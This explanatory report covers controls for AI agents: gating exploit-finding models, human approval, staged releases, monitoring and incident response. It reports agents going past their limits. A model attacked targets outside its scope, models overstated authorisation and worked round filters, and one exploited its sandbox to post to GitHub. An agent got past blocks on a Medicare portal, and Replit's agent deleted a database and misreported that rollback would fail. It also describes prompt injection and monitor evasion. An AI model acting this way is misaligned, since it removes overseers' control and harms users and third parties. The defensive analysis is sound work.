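Restricting access to a model's exploit-finding capability makes sense if the harm depends on who uses it and the developer can separate it from the model's ordinary uses. The developer must also be able to distinguish legitimate users from attackers. The restriction must hurt attackers more than defenders, as it would if refused attackers were left with weaker tools while legitimate defenders could apply for access.

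The premise about users is largely right. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security, and criminals with the same findings could have exploited them. But a model can still do harm when its user is trustworthy. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its scope without anyone asking it to. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers, and vetting users addresses only the first. So Maya needs the isolated machine even if the company trusts her completely.

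Developers have found it difficult to separate the capability from ordinary use. In June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for such a model to be released widely. That month it launched Fable 5 with filters it described to Axios as deliberately conservative. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak then prompted US export controls. Anthropic brought the models back with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though that figure covers only a known attack.

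Later tests of Fable 5.1 were more encouraging. Anthropic reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits but never obtained a complete one using Fable alone. In 10 of the 11 partial successes, the testers had split the job into requests that the policy allows, such as writing a fix and a test for it, which a filter could not block without also blocking ordinary programming.

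Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's filters produced about 60% fewer cyber security blocks than Fable 5.1's in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the newer safeguards equally robust. If they are, most of Fable 5.1's blocks stopped harmless work.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and agents

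Vetting can confirm Maya's identity and employer, but it cannot predict what she will do after a quarrel with her manager. The company's log makes misuse easier to trace and may discourage it, but a determined insider could still memorise a flaw and exploit it from home. Restricting her to listed repositories at least limits which systems she can study.

Someone who steals an account bypasses vetting, because the system treats them as the person the developer checked. The risk grows with the number of accounts. If each entitled account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independent of the others, the chance of losing at least one is about 4% with four accounts, 53% with 75 (the maximum for Red Team Access) and 95% with 300. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the group small and by using phishing-resistant login and short-lived credentials, which lower the chance of theft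 for each account.

Attackers may also apply for their own accounts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to strengthen the checks that keep unauthorised users out of Daybreak. More checks mean collecting more sensitive personal data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* notes that applicants must be willing to share extended identifying information. Anthropic has a contractor, Persona, hold the identity documents and selfies it collects.

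An agent can also use the capability through an approved person's session. If Maya starts a coding agent while logged in to her Defense Access workspace, every request the agent makes uses her approved access. A bug report with hidden instructions could then cause the agent to write an exploit, and the developer would see only a request from a verified defender.

The model itself may also exceed its authorisation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

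The company can reduce this risk by giving its agents separate identities, as it does for production access, and leaving those identities out of the entitled group. Maya should do her everyday coding in an ordinary workspace and open the restricted one only on the isolated machine, where the agent has no customer bug reports to read.

### Defenders who cannot get access

Restricting access hinders defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cyber security. Under Anthropic's scheme, independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can qualify only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Large companies can usually provide such evidence more easily. Axios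 reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to the early version of Mythos.

Limits on sharing findings can disadvantage the same smaller organisations. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed its rules for Glasswing partners amid pressure from lawmakers, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who argued that no contract should stop a company from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to individuals. It also offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

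More access would not necessarily make software more secure. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. The true share may be higher, and maintainers had little time to fix the most recently reported flaws. Even so, many of these projects need someone to write and check patches more than they need another tool to find flaws.

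### Open-weight models

Attackers may also be able to use open-weight models, which no vetting programme controls. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and try to remove their safeguards. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap applied to every new capability, one that a developer restricted in April would become available in open-weight models between August and November.

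Critics can fairly conclude that vetting mostly burdens people who follow the rules, since an attacker could get similar capabilities elsewhere by waiting as little as six months. OpenAI considers the capability unlikely to remain concentrated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* reports that Anthropic expected rivals to match its models' cyber abilities within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

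The objection is strong against permanent restrictions but much weaker against temporary ones, because a lead of a few months helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose the example company gets a five-month lead, or about 22 weeks, and finds 40 serious flaws in the first week. If it fixes two a week, it finishes before attackers catch up, but if it fixes one a week, 18 flaws are still open by then. The company would gain more from assigning another engineer to repairs than from buying a slightly better scanner.

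Each new generation of models also renews the lead, provided that the gap persists and nobody steals the weights. AISI's estimate covers two models and a set of test tasks, so the delay could be quite different for attacks on well-defended companies. On present evidence, it makes sense for developers to hold back their newest cyber capabilities for a few months, but refusing access to legitimate defenders protects hardly anyone once an open-weight model can do the same work.

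The example company still has reason to control its own use after that point. An employee could download an open-weight model and run it on a laptop, where no vendor checks who is using it and no traffic passes through the company's gateway. The approved-model list should therefore cover downloaded models as well as rented ones, and the company should allow exploit-finding models, whoever made them, only on the isolated machines.

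## Human approval and staged release of changes

An infrastructure agent constrained by permissions and sandboxes can still propose a harmful change to the systems it works on. Whether that change hurts customers depends on who reviews it and how quickly the pipeline applies it.

### Three kinds of human oversight

"Human oversight" can mean three jobs. In action approval, the agent waits for a person to allow or refuse a command before running it. In change review, the agent works without interruption and a person reads the finished change before it takes effect. In supervision, a person watches the agent and can stop it, but the agent doesn't wait for permission.

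Suppose Dana asks the infrastructure agent to repair the crashing service, and it deletes a log in the process. Under action approval, she might face 40 prompts and could refuse the deletion. Under change review, she would see 12 edited lines but not the deletion. Under supervision, she could watch the deletion happen but would have only seconds to react. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies want people to have control points throughout an agent's work: live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory approval for decisions, and auditing and reversibility afterwards.

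Approving a goal is weaker than any of these. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a bank, the clerk who enters a large payment cannot also release it. In software engineering, the author of a change does not approve it.

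An agent must not approve its own change, because whatever led it to make a bad change will probably affect its review as well. If a planted bug report leads the agent to open a port, the agent will probably also approve that change. A new session of the same agent is little better as a reviewer if it reads the same report.

An agent also should not decide when it needs approval, because it could avoid the check by classing a change as routine, either by mistake or because an attacker told it to. The system's designers or operators should make that decision, as the six agencies advise. At the example company, the agent must not be able to edit the rule that sends requests for open ports to a network engineer.

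An engineer who asks an agent to make a risky change shouldn't be its only approver. Otherwise, someone who steals the engineer's login could both assign the task and approve the result.

The agencies also recommend separating duties among agents, with roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". For example, an agent that reads customers' bug reports would not be permitted to request a deployment.

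The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. An agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and the organisation should hold any request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it. The agencies also advise regularly testing whether agents can bypass human approval.

The agencies advise widening an agent's access in phases, which they call progressive deployment. This doesn't limit how widely each change spreads, so a trusted agent could still send a bad setting to every server at once.

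### Does approval mean that someone checked?

Human approval protects production only if the approver has checked the change. For a long time, Claude Code asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

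A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them.

An experiment in the August account is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

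The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with a database they would have to restore themselves. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes don't easily explain the decline. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the alternative.

In auto mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The agent can read files, and edit them inside the project folder, without approval. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so neither can lead it to a bad decision. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. After three blocks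 in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

Anthropic's March figures show the effect of adding the second check:

| Checks used | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but incorrectly classified the user as having consented to it. In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw, which is broadly consistent with the March result.

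Suppose the example company's agents send 20,000 actions a week to such a classifier, and two of them are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would block about 80 harmless actions a week and miss a dangerous one about every three weeks. People who noticed only 13.6% of dangerous commands would miss nearly two a week. Auto mode is a large improvement on people approving actions by reflex, but it is too unreliable to be production's only safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

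### Reviewing twice as many changes

Reviewing finished changes avoids most of the prompts, but AI also increases the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change submitted for review, and merging adds it to the main version.) The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

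Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably does not account for all of this. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own AI use was associated with a 1.46-fold increase. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

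| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a human-written comment in review | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may approve a change without comment because they read it closely and found nothing wrong, but this pattern is what one would expect if their attention were fixed.

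Despite the reduced review, the usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, held steady or fell slightly. If reviewers had started approving many changes that visibly broke the product, reverts should have risen. As He and colleagues conclude, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

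A flat revert rate is weak evidence about flaws that nobody has noticed, or that engineers fixed with a new change instead of a revert. A revert for a misaligned button also counts the same as one for an exposed database. Suppose 2% of changes are reverts, and the share of changes that open a dangerous port doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Even if engineers notice and revert every one, the revert rate rises only from 2.0% to about 2.1%. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers let more changes through.

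At the example company, the billing team's reviewers handle 60 changes a week and spend 20 minutes on each, or 20 hours in total. A similar increase, to 2.09 times the volume, would give them about 125 changes to review in the same 20 hours, or 9.6 minutes for each. The changes may also be longer. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. With the same growth, the billing team's reading time would fall from 34 seconds a line to about nine.

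Studies disagree about whether reviewers treat AI-written changes differently. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to receive human review, but took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because agents got narrower tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that people at 224 organisations reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

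A company that tightens review only for AI-written changes may miss much of the problem. The same reviewers handle everyone's work, so when agents submit many changes, reviewers also have less time for human-written ones.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would soon require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon's retail site had suffered four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout.

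In a public statement, Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon had previously disputed a Financial Times report about its coding tool Kiro, according to GeekWire.

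The internal documents described in the press are harder to reconcile with Amazon's account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a briefing document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. This report and Amazon's denial could both be true if the extra checks applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. The sign-off rule remains unconfirmed.

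Amazon's explanation of the AI-related incident also suggests that a sign-off rule would have been only a partial fix. The company said its systems had allowed one team's error to have a broader impact than it should have. A senior reviewer might have caught the error, but limiting its impact would have helped even if the reviewer had missed it.

### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, the pipeline applies a change to a small share of servers, checks the results and then extends it to more. A stop condition is a measured result that halts the release automatically.

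Suppose the example company's main service handles a million requests a day, and 0.1% of them normally fail. The pipeline applies each change to 1% of the servers for an hour. Those servers handle about 417 requests in that time, usually with one failure or none. The company sets the stop condition at five failures. A change that breaks 5% of requests would cause about 21 failures, so the pipeline would almost certainly stop it. A change that doubles the normal failure rate would trigger the stop only about once in 600 such hours. The company would be more likely to notice the increase once half the servers had the change, when those servers would have about 42 failures an hour instead of 21.

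Stop conditions detect only what the company measures. An open port causes no failed requests, so the company would need a separate scan for ports that outsiders can reach. The agent must not be able to edit the stop conditions, or it could raise the limit in the same change that causes the failures.

When a release stops, a rollback returns the servers to the last working version. This quickly reverses a change to a memory setting, but it can't recover stolen records or restore deleted data. Staging may not limit a deletion either, because if all the servers share one database, the first server to delete a table deletes it for all of them.

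When a change includes an irreversible step, the company should put that step last. To replace a column of customer addresses, for example, it could add the new column, run the service on it for a month and only then delete the old one.

The company also needs backups that the agent cannot reach, in a separate account whose credentials neither the agent nor the pipeline holds. The account should block the deletion of any backup before a fixed date. Someone should regularly restore a backup to check that it works. With daily backups, the company could still lose up to a day of data.

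In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and hosting it on Replit. By his public account, the agent deleted his production database after he had told it to make no further changes without permission. It then reported that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

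Replit's software did not enforce Lemkin's instruction. A mandatory prompt before the deletion would have given him a chance to refuse, though he might have approved it without reading it. Separating the databases is a stronger fix because it works even if the user isn't paying attention. The agent's mistaken advice about the rollback is a good reason to test recovery in advance instead of asking an agent whether it is possible.

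### Fewer approvals, fixed checks or a second model

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people engage with larger decisions, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they noticed a danger. Approving a plan also can't cover what the agent decides later, for example after reading a hostile bug report.

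The billing team could use fixed rules to approve 65 of its 125 weekly changes without human review. Reviewers would then have 20 minutes again for each of the other 60. But an attacker would try to make a harmful change look like one of the 65, so the team should choose which changes skip review by what they can affect and how easily someone can reverse them. It should still release those changes in stages.

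Automated checks can enforce many of these rules, and they work as well on the 125th change as on the first. But someone still has to think of each rule, as with permissions.

A second model can judge cases that are hard to write into a rule, such as whether a change goes beyond what Dana asked for. There is little evidence that this works for reviewing finished changes. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, had a model review five files from AI agent projects, in which a human quality engineer had recorded eight defects. In repeated tests, the model fully identified about a quarter of them. The sample is tiny, and three of the eight defects concerned the presentation of a single document, so the result is weak evidence of how well models find security flaws.

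Kwon also argues that a model reviewing its own work is likely to have the same blind spots that caused the defect. The same concern applies, to a lesser extent, when a person and a model review the same change. If the company's reviewers miss 10% of bad changes and a second model misses 17%, both would miss 1.7% if their errors were independent. If they tend to miss the same subtle changes, both could miss close to 10%.

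Attackers can also target a second model. In a pilot for Anthropic, the safety company Apollo Research injected synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7%.

It makes sense for the example company to run the fixed checks first, then use a second model to flag suspicious changes for human review. The second model should not be able to waive human review of changes that are hard to reverse. This arrangement would give people time to examine changes to the network, customer data and backups.

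The company should also test its reviewers, because a record of approvals doesn't show whether they checked the changes. It could plant two bad changes a week in the review queue, with the pipeline set to reject them even if someone approves them. If reviewers missed ten of the 100 changes planted over 50 weeks, the true miss rate would be roughly 5% to 18%. If reviewers miss more when the queue is long, the company should slow the agent down or add reviewers.

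## Monitoring, shutdown and incident response

Some bad changes will get past the reviewers and into production. The damage they do depends partly on how quickly the example company can notice them and stop the agent. The company also has to work out what happened, or the same thing may happen again after the restart.

### Reconstructing an agent's action

At 02:10 one night, a scan finds that the company's customer database accepts connections from the internet. The pipeline opened the port at 01:52, as part of a change that the infrastructure agent proposed for Dana and a reviewer approved the evening before. A hidden instruction in a bug report could explain the change. So could an honest mistake, a shortcut the agent chose by itself, or a thief with the agent's token. To tell these apart, the company needs five kinds of record:

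| Record | What it should contain | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Dana's request, the standing instructions and everything the agent read | The gateway to the model provider |
| Version | The exact model, harness, tools and settings in use | The gateway and the harness |
| Tool calls | Every call, including those that a control refused | The harness and the credential proxy |
| Identity | Which agent acted, for whom, and with which credential | The policy service |
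| Effect | What changed on the network, and who then connected to the database | The systems that received the requests |

A customer can edit a bug report after the agent reads it, so the gateway should save the text as the agent received it.

An agent's own log leaves out much of its activity. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), monitoring the operating system's kernel reveals about seven processes for every action an agent logs. The figure comes from Sysdig, which sells a kernel-monitoring tool, but it is plausible because a single logged command to run tests can start many programs. An agent may also gain a new skill or connection during a job, so recording the version only at the start isn't enough.

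In August 2026 CISA published a reference architecture for logging. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) explains that a log can be useless in an incident if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or contains only summaries. CISA also treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. The on-call engineer could ask a model to find the relevant log entries, but should then read those entries directly.

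Federal agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for 12, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. The previous rule required 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cheaper "cold" storage for priority logs. Neither rule binds the example company, but six months is a reasonable target. Full agent records are large, however, and Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) warn in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that keeping every model call and reasoning step can become impractical. The company could keep full records for its medium- and high-tier agents, and only the tool calls and their effects for the documentation agent.

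### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own records can delete evidence of what it did, as the patching agent in the six agencies' example did with the firewall logs. It can also add false entries. One stating that Dana had approved the port could send investigators after the wrong person. An attacker could also plant text in the logs to mislead a model that reads them.

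The gateway, the database and the other systems should send their log entries to a separate account that accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions. The agent's credentials should give it no access to that account. The harness usually runs on the same machine as the agent, so the agent may be able to alter the harness's log. Investigators should check that log against the records of the systems that received the requests.

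Whoever controls the logging system can hide an attack, which is why CISA classes it as "a security-critical capability". The logs will contain customer records and perhaps passwords, so the company also has to limit who can read them.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set a task's scope or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

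A footnote adds that actions resulting from prompt injection, or from a model that someone has deliberately backdoored, count as instructed. The definition therefore excludes some events that the example company would regard as serious:

| Event | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a bug report makes the agent open a port | No, because an attacker directed it |
| The agent sets a service's memory too low and the service crashes | No, because it broke no policy or control |
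| A spending limit blocks the agent's change, so the agent raises the limit | Yes, if the action is significant |
| The agent tries to raise the limit and the pipeline refuses | Probably a near-miss |
| A sandbox blocks a command planted on a web page, and the agent switches off the sandbox to run it | Arguably yes, because nobody told it to switch off the sandbox |

The exclusion makes sense for finding causes. If an agent raises a spending limit unprompted, its developer has a problem with the model's behaviour, but if an attacker tricked the agent into doing it, the operator also has to find out how hostile text reached an agent that could change spending limits. The injected case can still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's existing definition, so some guidance still covers it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may divide its general incident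 guidance along similar lines, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction.

The company's emergency plan should apply to any unauthorised agent action, meaning one outside the scope the company set for the agent. At 02:10 nobody knows why the port is open, and if the plan applied only to control incidents, the engineer would have to rule out prompt injection before acting. The company should classify the cause later, and will need the saved text of the bug report to do so.

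### Preparation and detection

The document's first practice covers the technical controls on the agent, and the second covers the organisation around it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills, criteria for scoring the severity of incidents, and a channel through which outsiders can report harm. They also recommend that operators work with independent auditors. According to a summary in the National Law Review, operators should assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and go ahead only if their leadership is satisfied. One assessment can cover many runs, so the example company would not need 2,000 assessments a week.

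Practice 3 is monitoring for unexpected activity. The operator defines what each agent may do, then watches the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. The agencies suggest canaries, such as a decoy file outside the agent's boundary that raises an alert when something opens it. Practice 4 is protecting the monitors. Agents should have no access to them, red teams should attack them, and operators should assume the text a monitor reads may contain an attack on the monitor.

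A monitor that judges behaviour will raise many false alarms. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a detector that looks for dangerous activity across whole agent sessions. Snowflake reviewed 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 as dangerous and 561 as authorised work. The other 28 were uncertain or needed more context. Much of the authorised work was security review and troubleshooting, which looks a lot like an attack. The detector mainly looks for people misusing agents, so its accuracy may differ for agents that exceed their scope unprompted. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how many dangerous ones the detector missed.

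If a monitor flagged 1% of the example company's tasks and had the same accuracy, staff would get 20 alerts a week, of which about one every ten days would be real. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take five hours a week. That is manageable, though false alarms can cause the same fatigue as approval prompts.

Waiting for a person also takes time. Srikumar and Nguyen note that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The example company's infrastructure agent would start about 24 tasks in that time. The monitor should therefore be able to pause an agent without waiting for a person. A mistaken one-hour pause would delay only about 12 tasks, but before allowing automatic pauses, the company should check which operations it can safely interrupt halfway through.

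OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% of the computing power used by the models it monitors, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how monitoring led the company to halt internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one test on a public benchmark, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub. After an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results to GitHub. This would probably count as a control incident, because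 the benchmark's instructions were not an attack.

OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because steps that each looked acceptable could together produce a result nobody would have approved. It paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

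OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that they caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and it judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and said that after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention. That claim covers only this internal use, and in the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a separate evaluation.

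OpenAI gives no detection rate, and it applies the term "low severity" loosely. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on that machine. A time-out, rather than a safeguard, prevented the command from running. On one of the example company's production servers, the same command could have caused an outage.

The pause is better evidence of good practice than the test results. OpenAI released the model to a limited group first, monitored it, and was able to withdraw it. The example company can do the same by releasing a new agent to one team before the others.

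### Stopping the agent at the example company

Practices 5 and 6 cover the response. The agencies want operators to preserve evidence, shut down affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. They also want a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or something tampers with it. The on-call engineer at the example company might proceed like this:

| Time | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Revoke the agent's tokens and suspend its identity | A thief could keep using a copied token after the agent stops |
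| 02:11 | Close the port, block the agent at the gateway and hold all pipeline releases | Open connections may outlast a revoked token |
| 02:12 | Pause the agent's virtual machines and those of similar agents | Other agents may have read the same bug report |
| 02:20 | Copy the machines, logs, settings and bug report to the protected account | Rebuilding the machines would destroy evidence |
| 03:00 | Try the old tokens, scan the network, and search for accounts, keys or queued changes the agent left behind | The agent or an attacker may still have a way in |

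Stopping the agent first does nothing about a stolen token or a second agent that it started. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop similarly said that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent with access to many tools and services. A script should run the first three steps together, because the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds.

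The company destroys each virtual machine after its task, so the machine on which the agent proposed the change no longer exists and the gateway's records are essential. The script should also suspend automatic destruction for any machine still running.

Revoking leaked credentials can be hard, as CISA learned in May 2026 after a contractor put keys to its cloud systems in a public code repository. In *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*, Bennet (2026) reports that the agency removed the repository from public view, kept a copy for investigators, took its development environment offline and reset the credentials. But CISA had no response plan for GitHub or cloud incidents and had to write one during the incident, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Replacing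 the keys also took longer than expected because many systems depended on them.

The example company can find such dependencies in a drill. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises organisations to list the identities their software uses and to decide beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production. From such a list, the engineer could tell whether holding all releases at 02:11 also blocks an urgent repair.

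Investigators next need to find out what the agent and any intruder did. This can be slow. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by the vendor WanAware in which 90% of IT leaders believed they could find and remove such an agent, while 26% expected to be able to gauge its impact within minutes. In this case, the database's connection log matters most because it shows whether anyone read customer records while the port was open. If investigators use a model to help, the agencies advise having people and a model from a different family check its findings.

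### Verifying containment and restarting

Practice 7 sets conditions for a restart. The operator rebuilds the agent's environment from versions it has verified, fixes the weakness the agent used, and tests the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanism. It also checks whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Someone then documents the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

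If the fix is a warning in the agent's instructions, replaying the incident once without a failure is weak evidence that the warning works, because the agent might have ignored the hidden text that time anyway. If the fix is a pipeline rule against unapproved ports, resubmitting the original change once is enough to show that the rule blocks it.

The agent could restart with read-only access and regain its other permissions after a few uneventful days. If the incident happened during training, the agencies advise frontier developers to avoid recovery methods that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect later. For example, a model penalised only when a monitor catches it might learn to evade the monitor.

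### Notification and the Services Australia case

The remaining practices cover reporting. Under practice 8, operators notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Practice 9 is to notify government, starting with any legally required reports. The agencies also ask for voluntary reports that explain why the agent acted as it did. Practice 10 is to inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

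A breach in Australia shows how long notification can take. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Services Australia, which runs the portal, said the agent also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining.

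| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the activity in a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

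The August and later September dates come from *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done for about eight of the 12 weeks before the email. Services Australia did not notice either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Better monitoring could have prevented most of the delay. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had no record of the intrusion when the email arrived.

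OpenAI was responsible for the next four weeks of delay. It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company should promptly tell the organisation that has to fix a flaw, even though it may have good reason to delay publication while the flaw remains open. A short message in August with the date, the affected page and a contact would have been enough to start work.

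The agency then lost more time because it checked the inbox once a day and the inbox also attracted hoaxes. Other organisations have the same weakness. The researcher who found CISA's leaked keys had sent nine emails without an answer before a reporter contacted CISA about them. The example company should publish a security address that goes straight to the on-call engineer, and keep a list of such addresses for the organisations its agents deal with.

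### Deployers and outside victims

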